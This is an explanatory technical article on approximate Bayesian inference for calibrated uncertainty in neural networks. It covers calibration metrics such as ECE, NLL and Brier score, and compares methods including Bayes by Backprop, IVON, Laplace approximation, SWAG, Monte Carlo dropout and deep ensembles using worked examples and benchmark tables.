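# Approximate Bayesian inference for calibrated uncertainty in neural networks, and what it costs

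## Calibration, and how averaging over weights produces uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that ordinary training fixes at one value each. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, giving more influence to those that the training data make more plausible. The purpose is to produce calibrated probabilities, so that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by MacKay in 1992 and Neal in 1995. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it, and every approximation requires more memory or more computation during training or prediction.

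### Calibration and its usual measure

A network that classifies inputs assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its confidence is the highest of these. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that estimates the probability of retinal disease from a scan of the eye. If it is calibrated, half of the scans it scores at 50% come from diseased eyes. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 30% probability of disease differently from one with a 0.1% probability, although "healthy" is the more likely answer for both. A wrong probability can do harm even when the top answer is right.

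Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

and found that the larger image classifiers of that time violated it in one direction. A five-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, but they offered a plausible mechanism. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by moving the probabilities closer to 1. In one of their runs, error on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the probabilities themselves got worse.

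The common summary of such mismatches is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 78 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 57 are correct. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.03. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.075. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, mostly because of the predictions at 0.9.

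### Why papers report other scores beside ECE

A useless predictor can have an ECE of zero. Suppose a test set contains half cat photographs and half dog photographs, and a program gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for every one. Its confidence is 50% and it is right 50% of the time, so its ECE is zero. A network that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time is far more useful, but its ECE is worse, at 0.05.

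Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that replacing the top probability of every prediction with the model's overall accuracy also reduces the ECE to zero, with no loss of accuracy. The doctor with two very different patients would then see the same number for both. Heiss and colleagues accept that a very high ECE is a bad sign, but in their experiments, a method of combining classifiers that came second overall on the other metrics was among the worst on ECE.

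The remedy is to report a score that nobody can improve by shading the probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true answer:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

With natural logarithms, NLL is measured in nats. If a prediction gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, the NLL is 0.11 nats; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. If the true probabilities are q and the predicted ones are p, the expected NLL is the entropy of q, which no forecaster can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is zero only when p equals q. The expected NLL is therefore lowest only when p equals q, which makes NLL a strictly proper scoring rule. In the photograph example, the constant program has an NLL of 0.693 and the overconfident network 0.346, so NLL correctly ranks the network as better.

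The Brier score is also strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. (Some papers add this up over the classes and some divide by their number, so Brier scores from two papers may differ by a constant factor.) It has a convenient decomposition, which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give as

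Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

The 200 predictions from the ECE example illustrate the terms when each confidence is scored against whether the answer was right. Overall accuracy is 0.675, so the uncertainty is 0.675 × 0.325, or about 0.219. Resolution, which measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, is 0.011. Reliability, the average squared calibration gap, is about 0.008. Adding reliability to uncertainty and subtracting resolution gives a total of 0.216. The constant program has perfect reliability but no resolution, a failure that ECE does not detect.

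Proper scores have weaknesses too. Ovadia and colleagues note that NLL can over-emphasise very small probabilities. A single test example whose true answer received a probability of one in a million adds as much to the total NLL as about 130 examples whose true answers received 0.9. NLL also mixes accuracy with calibration, so a fall in NLL does not by itself show which of them improved. This is a good reason to report both ECE and NLL, since ECE isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, while NLL penalises predictors that achieve a low ECE by discarding information.

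### What binning does to ECE

ECE depends on the bins as well as on the network. If 63 of the 100 predictions at 0.6 in the earlier example were correct instead of 57, the ECE with separate bins would still be 0.075. With all 200 predictions in one bin, average confidence would be 0.75 and accuracy 0.705, which gives an ECE of only 0.045. The error is smaller because underconfidence in one group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) contains a short proof that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it.

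Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because they show gaps that come from luck alone. A perfectly calibrated network will show an average gap of about 0.10 in a bin of ten predictions at 0.8, and about 0.01 in a bin of a thousand. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an extreme example in which each case has its own true probability, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports those true probabilities never gives the same number twice, so every prediction sits in its own bin, where the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The measured ECE is then at least 1/3, however large the sample, whereas a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hartline and colleagues also proved that the constant forecast does at least as well as the true probabilities on every calibration measure known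 before theirs. Their replacement splits the predictions into two bins at a random point and averages a squared error over all such points. Reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value.

The estimated ECE depends on the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the binned estimate of squared ECE has a bias that fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test examples. One recommendation it cites is to let the number of bins grow as the cube root of the sample size, so ten times as many bins would require a thousand times as many examples. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because almost all the confidences the model reported were a few round values such as 95 and 100. *V-ECE* (2026) notes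 that binning the full set of class probabilities, rather than only the top one, scales poorly with the number of classes, and proposes fitting a classifier instead of using a histogram.

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a tiny change in predictions can make ECE jump. Suppose half the inputs always have label 0 and half always have label 1. Predicting 0.5 for everything gives an ECE of zero. Predicting 0.499 for the inputs labelled 0 and 0.501 for the others is almost the same and, if anything, better, but it gives an ECE of 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) lists this discontinuity among the defects of ECE and reports no consensus, even within a single field, on how to measure distance from calibration. Small differences in ECE between methods therefore deserve little weight, especially across papers that bin differently.

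Each of these scores applies only to the data used to compute it. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. Such a change in inputs between training and use is called a distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration after a shift. Much of the interest in Bayesian methods comes from the hope that they will be better calibrated in these conditions.

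### From one set of weights to a distribution

Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well. Usually many other sets fit about equally well, but they can produce different predictions for an input unlike any in the training data. The output of a network with one set of weights doesn't show how much those predictions differ.

The Bayesian treatment keeps all of them. Write θ for a complete set of weights and D for the training data. Before training one chooses a prior p(θ), commonly a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them:

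p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the data and the prior. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This integral is the posterior predictive distribution, also called the Bayesian model average.

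The trouble lies in the denominator p(D), the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write it out as

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ,

an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. For a single θ the integrand is easy: one pass through the training data gives it. But ResNet-18, a small image classifier by present standards, has 11.2 million weights. If one tried only two values for each, the number of combinations would run to more than three million digits, and every combination would need its own pass. Trying random weights from the prior does not help either, because almost all of them fit the data terribly, while nearly the whole integral comes from a tiny region that random trials would never hit. And the network is too nonlinear for an exact formula. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*,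 accordingly name the dimension of θ as the key obstacle.

What remains computable is the ratio of two posterior probabilities, since p(D) cancels. One can tell that some weights are a thousand times as plausible as others without knowing how plausible either set is. Approximate methods make do with this. If a method can supply S sets of weights θ₁, …, θ_S drawn from the posterior, or from something near it, a plain average replaces the integral:

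p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

Each θₛ is a weight draw, one complete set of network weights. If the draws are independent, the random error of the average is proportional to 1/√S, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Exact Bayesian inference is guaranteed to represent a model's uncertainty accurately if the prior is the true one, according to Heiss and colleagues. Rudner and Toner state the guarantee without this condition and write that approximation forfeits it. For neural networks, Heiss and colleagues note, the prior is often unknown or wrong. There is no good reason to believe, for example, that the weights of an image classifier follow independent normal distributions. Even a perfect approximation to the posterior could therefore be miscalibrated, and an imperfect one might be better calibrated by accident, so each method's calibration has to be measured.

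### A worked average

Take a question with two possible answers and three weight draws. They give the first answer probabilities of 0.98, 0.70 and 0.30, and the average is 0.66. A network that happened to have only the first set of weights would have given 98%. Averaging has lowered the confidence, and it has done so because the draws disagree; had all three given 0.98, the average would have stayed at 0.98. (One has to average the probabilities themselves. Averaging the raw scores from which the network computes them would give 0.79 here.)

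Whatever the prior, the NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the separate draws, because the logarithm is concave. If the first answer is true, the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.42 nats, while the three draws have a mean NLL of 0.53. If the second is true, the figures are 1.08 and 1.82. The same guarantee does not hold for ECE, because averaging individually calibrated draws can produce an underconfident prediction.

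Entropy makes it possible to say how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p, summed over the answers; for two answers it runs from 0 when one of them is certain to 0.69 nats at fifty-fifty. Researchers split it as follows:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the draws + disagreement

The averaged prediction of 0.66 has an entropy of about 0.64 nats. The three draws have entropies of 0.10, 0.61 and 0.61, with a mean of 0.44. The difference of 0.20 nats measures the disagreement between the draws and is called the mutual information between the answer and the weights.

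This disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the part due to limited data. More training examples rule out more weight settings, so the remaining draws agree more closely, and in the limit of infinite data this part vanishes. The remaining 0.44 nats count as aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to noise in the data. For example, a blurred photograph may fit two labels however many other photographs the network has seen. Three draws that all gave 0.66 would produce the same average and the same total entropy with no disagreement. Heiss and colleagues compare the two situations to consulting several doctors, who may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or may each make a confident diagnosis that contradicts the others'. When the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, variance replaces entropy, and the total variance is the average of the variances within the draws plus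 the variance of their means.

The distinction helps in choosing which examples to pay experts to label. Those with high epistemic uncertainty are the most useful, since the network learns little from labels for very noisy inputs. The distinction also matters for inputs unlike the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, but its uncertainty also grows. Draws from a good approximation to the posterior should likewise agree where there are data and spread apart where there are none.

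The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, however, depends partly on what the model includes. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but adding location explains much of it. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point with a die, which is random only for a model that does not track its motion, though they make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay. The entropy formula can also understate disagreement. Two draws with predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite answers, but their disagreement comes to only 0.02 nats because both are close to 0.5.

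### Three costs and four views

Three draws are far too few to estimate an average precisely. With the spread above, the standard error of the 0.66 average is about 0.20, and it would still be about 0.06 with 30 draws. More draws require more computation for training, more copies of the weights in memory, and more forward passes (runs of an input through the network) per prediction.

Training compute, memory and prediction compute can vary separately. Five independently trained networks need five training runs, memory for five copies, and five forward passes per prediction. A method that stores a mean and a width for every weight needs memory for the equivalent of two copies and can supply any number of draws, but each draw it uses still takes a forward pass. Training happens once, whereas forward passes recur with every prediction, and in a car or a robot they may be the tightest limit.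 For large language models, memory becomes the difficulty. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes, and ten full copies would fill 160.

Researchers hold four views about which of these trade-offs are worthwhile. Supporters of variational inference choose a simple family of distributions over the weights and use optimisation to find the member closest to the posterior. Supporters of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) run a random walk designed to visit weights in proportion to their posterior probability, and keep some of the weights it visits as draws. Others train a deep ensemble, which is several networks started independently from different random weights, and average their predictions. The fourth view, which calls for the least computation, is that one network and one forward pass can be enough with a lightweight correction such as temperature scaling, which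 rescales the network's confidence by a single fitted number, or a measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

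## The case for fitting a distribution over the weights

Ordinary training finds good values for millions of weights by following gradients. Variational inference uses the same tools to fit a distribution over them, so improvements in optimisers, hardware and software for ordinary training help Bayesian inference too.

*The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) takes this view furthest. It derives the standard deep learning tools stochastic gradient descent, RMSprop and dropout from a single Bayesian formula, and interprets ordinary training as a crude approximation to Bayesian inference. On this view, a better approximation need not take much more computation. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) presents an optimiser built to demonstrate this on large networks. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) more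 modestly proposes leaving training unchanged and fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) around the weights it finds.

### The variational objective

Let q(θ) be a candidate distribution over the weights. Its mismatch with the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ | D)],

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. By Bayes' rule, log p(θ | D) equals log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D). Substituting this gives

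KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D).

The last term contains the intractable integral, but it does not depend on q, so minimising the sum of the other two terms, called the variational objective, also minimises the whole. The expected loss, E_q[−log p(D | θ)], is the training NLL summed over the examples and averaged over weight draws. It is lowest for distributions concentrated on weights that fit the data. The KL divergence to the prior penalises q for moving away from what was plausible before training.

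The most common choice for q gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independent of all the others. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation s, the KL term for one weight is

log(s/σ) + (μ² + σ²)/(2s²) − ½.

*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the μ² part is ordinary weight decay, the penalty on large weights that most training runs already include. The logarithmic term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which stops the distribution from collapsing to a point.

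A single weight shows how the two terms settle on a width. Suppose that near its minimum the summed training loss is a parabola in this weight with curvature H, meaning that the slope changes by H for each unit the weight moves. Spreading the weight out adds Hσ²/2 to the expected loss. Setting the derivative of the whole objective with respect to σ to zero gives

σ² = 1/(H + 1/s²).

With 50,000 training examples, an average curvature of 0.5 per example and 1/s² = 10, σ is 0.006, so the data constrain the weight to a narrow range. A weight that has no effect on the training loss keeps the prior's much larger width of 0.32.

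Fixing every σ and replacing the expected loss with the loss at the mean reduces this objective to that of ordinary training, the usual loss plus weight decay. Khan and Rue obtain gradient descent this way, and Newton's method by also letting the covariance of q vary. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) also treats variational inference as a generalisation of loss minimisation. Khan and Rue explicitly do not claim that popular optimisers work well because they can be derived this way, so the case for fitting a distribution has to rest on experiments.

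### One step of Bayes by Backprop

The expected loss is an average over infinitely many networks, and training needs its gradient with respect to every μ and σ. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to estimate that gradient without bias from a single weight draw. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, writes each weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Once ε has a value, w is an ordinary function of μ and σ, and backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing gradients) works as usual. One training step goes as follows:

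1. Draw a value of ε for every weight.
2. Set w = μ + σε. To keep σ positive, the algorithm stores a number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).
3. Run a mini-batch, the small group of training examples used for one gradient step, through the network with weights w. Compute the gradient g of the loss, including the prior's contribution, with respect to w.
4. Move μ a small step against g.
5. Move ρ a small step against (gε − 1/σ) × dσ/dρ.

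The general formula of Blundell and colleagues has more terms, but they cancel for a Gaussian q. If a weight has μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.10, and we draw ε = 1.2, then w = 0.62. If g is 15, gε − 1/σ is 18 − 10 = 8, and σ shrinks because the loss rises steeply in the direction of the displacement. If g is 5, the result is 6 − 10 = −4, and σ grows. Averaged over many draws, the two effects balance at the width derived above.

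Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training, but the number of trained parameters doubles. For ResNet-18, it rises from 11.2 million to 22.4 million. In return, one trains what Blundell and colleagues call an infinite ensemble of networks, since one can draw any number of sets of weights from the fitted distribution.

The objective contains the KL term only once for the whole training set, so training with mini-batches means dividing that term among them. The obvious choice is to give each mini-batch in a pass through the data an equal share. Blundell and colleagues preferred to give the first mini-batch about half of the KL term, the next about a quarter, and so on, which makes the prior dominate early in each pass and the data later.

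On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method classified about as well as dropout, but it did not scale well. Every training step perturbs all the weights with fresh noise, so the gradients vary a lot from step to step. Shen and colleagues list this variance and poor priors among the proposed explanations for the slow progress that followed. By 2024, many researchers believed that variational training had to give up accuracy to get better uncertainty estimates.

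### IVON, line by line

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), the optimiser of Shen and colleagues, minimises the same objective but follows the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much a change in the parameters changes the distribution. Khan and Rue show that for Gaussians this resembles Newton's method. The optimiser divides the gradient by a running estimate of the curvature and uses the same estimate to set the variance. An earlier method of this type, VOGN, had to square the gradient of each training example separately. Training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, took 0.68 hours with VOGN and 0.38 hours with ordinary training. IVON avoids squaring each example's gradient separately by estimating curvature from a gradient it has already computed.

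For each weight, IVON stores a mean m, a running average of gradients g and a running curvature estimate h. N is the number of training examples, δ the strength of weight decay, α the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change. The constant h₀ is the starting value of h. Each step does the following:

1. Draw weights θ from the Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and compute the average mini-batch gradient ĝ at θ.
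2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
3. Update the average gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
4. Update the average curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Correct the average gradient for having started at zero: ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ), where t is the step number.
6. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ).
7. Recompute the width: σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)).

The curvature estimate works because displacing a weight changes the gradient in proportion to the curvature. Suppose m is at a minimum with curvature 0.5, and σ is 0.01. A draw displaced by 0.01 has a gradient of 0.005, so the estimate is 0.005 × 0.01/0.0001 = 0.5, which is correct. A displacement of 0.005 would give 0.125, and one of 0.02 would give 2. Single estimates are therefore very noisy, although their average is correct. If the gradient at m is not zero, an estimate can be negative.

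This is why h has to change slowly. Shen and colleagues typically set β₂ to 0.99999, which averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps. The squared term in the update of h keeps h + δ from falling below half its previous value in one step, so negative estimates can't produce a negative variance.

The width formula is the one derived for a single weight, with H = Nh and 1/s² = Nδ. But h also depends on h₀, which the user chooses, so the fitted width reflects both the measured curvature and this setting. With β₂ at 0.99999, and ignoring the squared term, h₀ still has a weight of 37% in the average after 100,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 runs described below.

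IVON closely resembles Adam, the most widely used optimiser for deep networks, which also stores two running averages per weight. Adam divides the gradient by the square root of an average of squared gradients, while IVON divides by h + δ without a square root. IVON computes σ from h, so it does not store σ separately. Training ResNet-20 took the same time and memory with either optimiser. Training the language model GPT-2 took about a fifth longer with IVON, at 18.5 hours against 15.0 for 125 million weights and 44.7 against 37.5 for 355 million. That difference is noticeable on a large run, though Shen and colleagues call the computational requirements "nearly identical". They attribute the extra time to the additional sampling step and to code they had not fully optimised.

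Shen and colleagues also used IVON's curvature estimate, h, to merge several fine-tuned language models into one, weighting each model by its curvature. This gave an average accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for the usual curvature estimate, which required another pass through all the data. They used IVON's variances to predict, during training, how well a network would do on unseen images.

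### GPT-2 and ImageNet results from 2024

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, using one weight draw per step. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity of 12.6 on held-out text, against 13.0 with AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token, so the NLL was 0.03 nats per token lower. Perplexity was also lower than with AdamW at 355 million weights (14.1 against 14.5) and at 125 million (17.9 against 18.1). Averaging the predictions of more than eight draws lowered perplexity further.

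No earlier variational method had trained language models of this size from scratch, and these results clearly show that one can do so without losing accuracy. It is harder to judge whether IVON is the better optimiser, because AdamW used settings from earlier work while IVON's came from a search on a smaller model, and IVON had more computing time for the same number of steps. The GPT-2 runs also provide little direct evidence about calibration, since perplexity, like NLL, also reflects accuracy. Daheim and colleagues later added a technique to IVON that reduces gradient noise, which improved GPT-2 training per gradient evaluation but not per hour.

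The image results do measure calibration. Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which has about 26 million weights, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They compared two standard optimisers, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with IVON. For IVON, they tested both a single prediction with the mean weights m and the average of predictions from 64 weight draws.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
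|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2 | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6 | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3 | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5 | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The comparison with AdamW, 0.066 against 0.022, overstates IVON's advantage because SGD is the stronger baseline for these networks. IVON lowers ECE by 0.016 relative to SGD, but the mean weights account for only 0.003 of that, which is less than the variation between SGD runs. The other 0.013 comes from averaging 64 draws, which takes 64 forward passes per image, so IVON needs at prediction the extra compute it avoids in training. For NLL, the mean weights alone give about two thirds of the improvement over SGD, probably because they are more accurate.

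On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, calibration depended even more on averaging. A ResNet-18 had an ECE of 0.152 with IVON's mean weights, worse than the 0.113 with SGD, and averaging reduced IVON's ECE to 0.021. But averaging can also make calibration worse. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the much smaller ResNet-20 had an ECE of 0.020 with both SGD and IVON's mean weights, and averaging raised IVON's ECE to 0.060. Averaging probably made that network underconfident, because it was already well calibrated and was right only about half the time.

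### Laplace, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout

Three methods that need less computation keep the ordinary training loss and obtain a distribution from the trained network or from the training process. Shen and colleagues distinguish them from IVON because none minimises the variational objective directly, although all three have variational interpretations.

The Laplace approximation is named after the eighteenth-century mathematician, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits MacKay's work of 1992 as the first extensive study of it for neural networks. One first trains a network as usual, with weight decay, to get weights θ*. Near θ*, where the slope is zero, the training loss L is approximately

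L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where H is now the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Anyone can apply it to a finished network, including one downloaded from the internet.

The difficulty is the size of H. For ResNet-18 it has more than 10¹⁴ entries, which take about 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only the diagonal leaves one number per weight but discards all correlations between weights. KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps some of them by handling each layer separately and approximating its block of H as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this means storing about half a million numbers instead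 of 69 billion. Another option is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain and leave the others fixed. Daxberger and colleagues recommend applying KFAC to the last layer only, which in their tests usually did better than fitting a distribution over all the weights after training.

Prediction also takes little compute when the uncertainty is restricted to the last layer. The network's class scores then have a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and variance given by a formula. With two classes and a score of mean a and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function of a/√(1 + πv/8). A score of 3 with no uncertainty gives a probability of 0.95, and the same score with a variance of 4 gives 0.87. This requires only one forward pass. For networks with uncertainty in all layers, *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*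 (2026) reports that practitioners still usually average over draws from the fitted Gaussian, and proposes a way to avoid this. The approach remains in active use, and *laplax* (2025) provides a software library for it.

Daxberger and colleagues found that their recommended version of Laplace added negligible time to training and prediction. On five datasets with realistic distribution shifts, such as tissue slides from other hospitals, it was much better calibrated than the plain network and competitive with deep ensembles and temperature scaling. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Laplace lowered the average confidence on images from other datasets from 76% to 69%. But it made the networks less confident in general, so confidence hardly became a better way to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The probability that a familiar image received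 higher confidence than an unfamiliar one rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%, whereas a deep ensemble reached 94.0%.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. In this phase, training continues at a constant learning rate so that the weights keep moving around a good region instead of settling. The average of these weights is the Gaussian's mean, and their scatter determines its covariance, including some correlations between weights. Shen and colleagues used the last 40 of 200 passes through the data for this phase and kept a covariance of rank 20, which requires memory for about 20 additional vectors the size of the network. Daxberger and colleagues found that SWAG took almost twice as long to train as an ordinary network, and more than ten times as long to predict with the recommended 30 draws from the Gaussian.

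Monte Carlo dropout requires the least change. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are active at prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off, runs each input through the network several times and averages the results. Each pass acts as a draw from the distribution over the weights. A network that already uses dropout needs no further training or additional memory, only more forward passes. However, the amount of randomness depends on the dropout rate, and with a fixed rate it does not shrink as training data accumulate, whereas epistemic uncertainty should.

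### The methods compared on CIFAR-10

Shen and colleagues tested all of these methods with ResNet-20, which has 272,000 weights. They chose a small problem because Bayes by Backprop is difficult to apply to larger ones. Most of the Bayesian methods averaged over 64 draws, but Monte Carlo dropout used 32 because more did not help. The deep ensemble consisted of five networks, and Multi-IVON combined five separately trained IVON models.

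| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.04 | 0.589 | 0.074 | 0.170 |
| SGD | 91.86 | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.139 |
| Laplace (last layer) | 91.52 | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85 | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| SWAG | 92.45 | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.112 |
| VOGN | 92.37 | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.111 |
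| IVON | 92.71 | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.57 | 0.198 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Multi-IVON | 94.37 | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.087 |

Among the methods that train only one network, IVON has the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score. Its lead over VOGN and SWAG is small, and on ECE it ties with VOGN and Monte Carlo dropout, which is far simpler. Bayes by Backprop is worse calibrated than plain SGD, so minimising the variational objective does not guarantee better calibration. Multi-IVON has the best NLL in the table but a higher ECE than any other Bayesian method except Laplace and Bayes by Backprop.

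Some of these figures depend heavily on tuning. Shen and colleagues varied IVON's starting curvature h₀ on this network and dataset. ECE was 0.007 at h₀ = 0.5, the value they used, but 0.039 at 0.1, which is no better than SGD, and 0.033 at 5. Accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 92.7%. The choice of h₀ therefore partly controls confidence, and the low ECE in the table depends on a good value. However, h₀ = 0.5 also gave low ECE for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet without further tuning. Laplace may have done worse than it should because Shen and colleagues fixed its prior to match the other methods, while Daxberger and colleagues advise tuning the prior after training.

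The ranking also changed when Shen and colleagues distorted the test images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. IVON was best under mild distortion, but SWAG clearly outperformed it when the distortion was severe.

### Whether independent Gaussians are too rigid

The main objection to these methods is that the fitted distribution differs in shape from the true posterior. A Gaussian covers the region around only one of the many solutions that fit the data. Bayes by Backprop, VOGN and IVON also treat the weights as independent, although they are correlated in the true posterior.

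Treating weights as independent can make predictions overconfident. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The data then fix their sum quite precisely but barely constrain their difference, so the posterior is a long, thin ridge. The independent Gaussians that minimise the KL divergence have standard deviations of only 0.14, because wider ones would put too much probability on either side of the ridge. The fitted distribution gives the difference between the weights a standard deviation of 0.2, when the true value is 2.0. Any prediction that depends on the difference will look ten times as certain as it should. The training data would have constrained the difference if predictions for the training inputs had depended on it, so the error mostly affects inputs unlike the training data.

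Shen and colleagues acknowledge that several theoretical papers have raised doubts about whether variational learning can work at all. One is Coker and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Wide mean-field Bayesian neural networks ignore the data* ("mean-field" means that the weights are assumed to be independent). Daxberger and colleagues, who advocate Gaussian approximations, also provide some support for the objection. They found that Laplace approximations with a diagonal covariance did significantly worse than those with KFAC, and they advise against using the diagonal version.

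Defenders reply mainly with experimental results. IVON assumes that the weights are independent and still gives good results on networks much larger than those in Blundell and colleagues' experiments. On a toy problem with a gap between two groups of data points, its uncertainty grew in the gap, where earlier variational methods had been overconfident. Daxberger and colleagues also cite Wilson and Izmailov's conjecture that covering only one solution matters less than it seems, because the relation between weights and outputs is so complicated that even a small region of weight space can contain many different functions.

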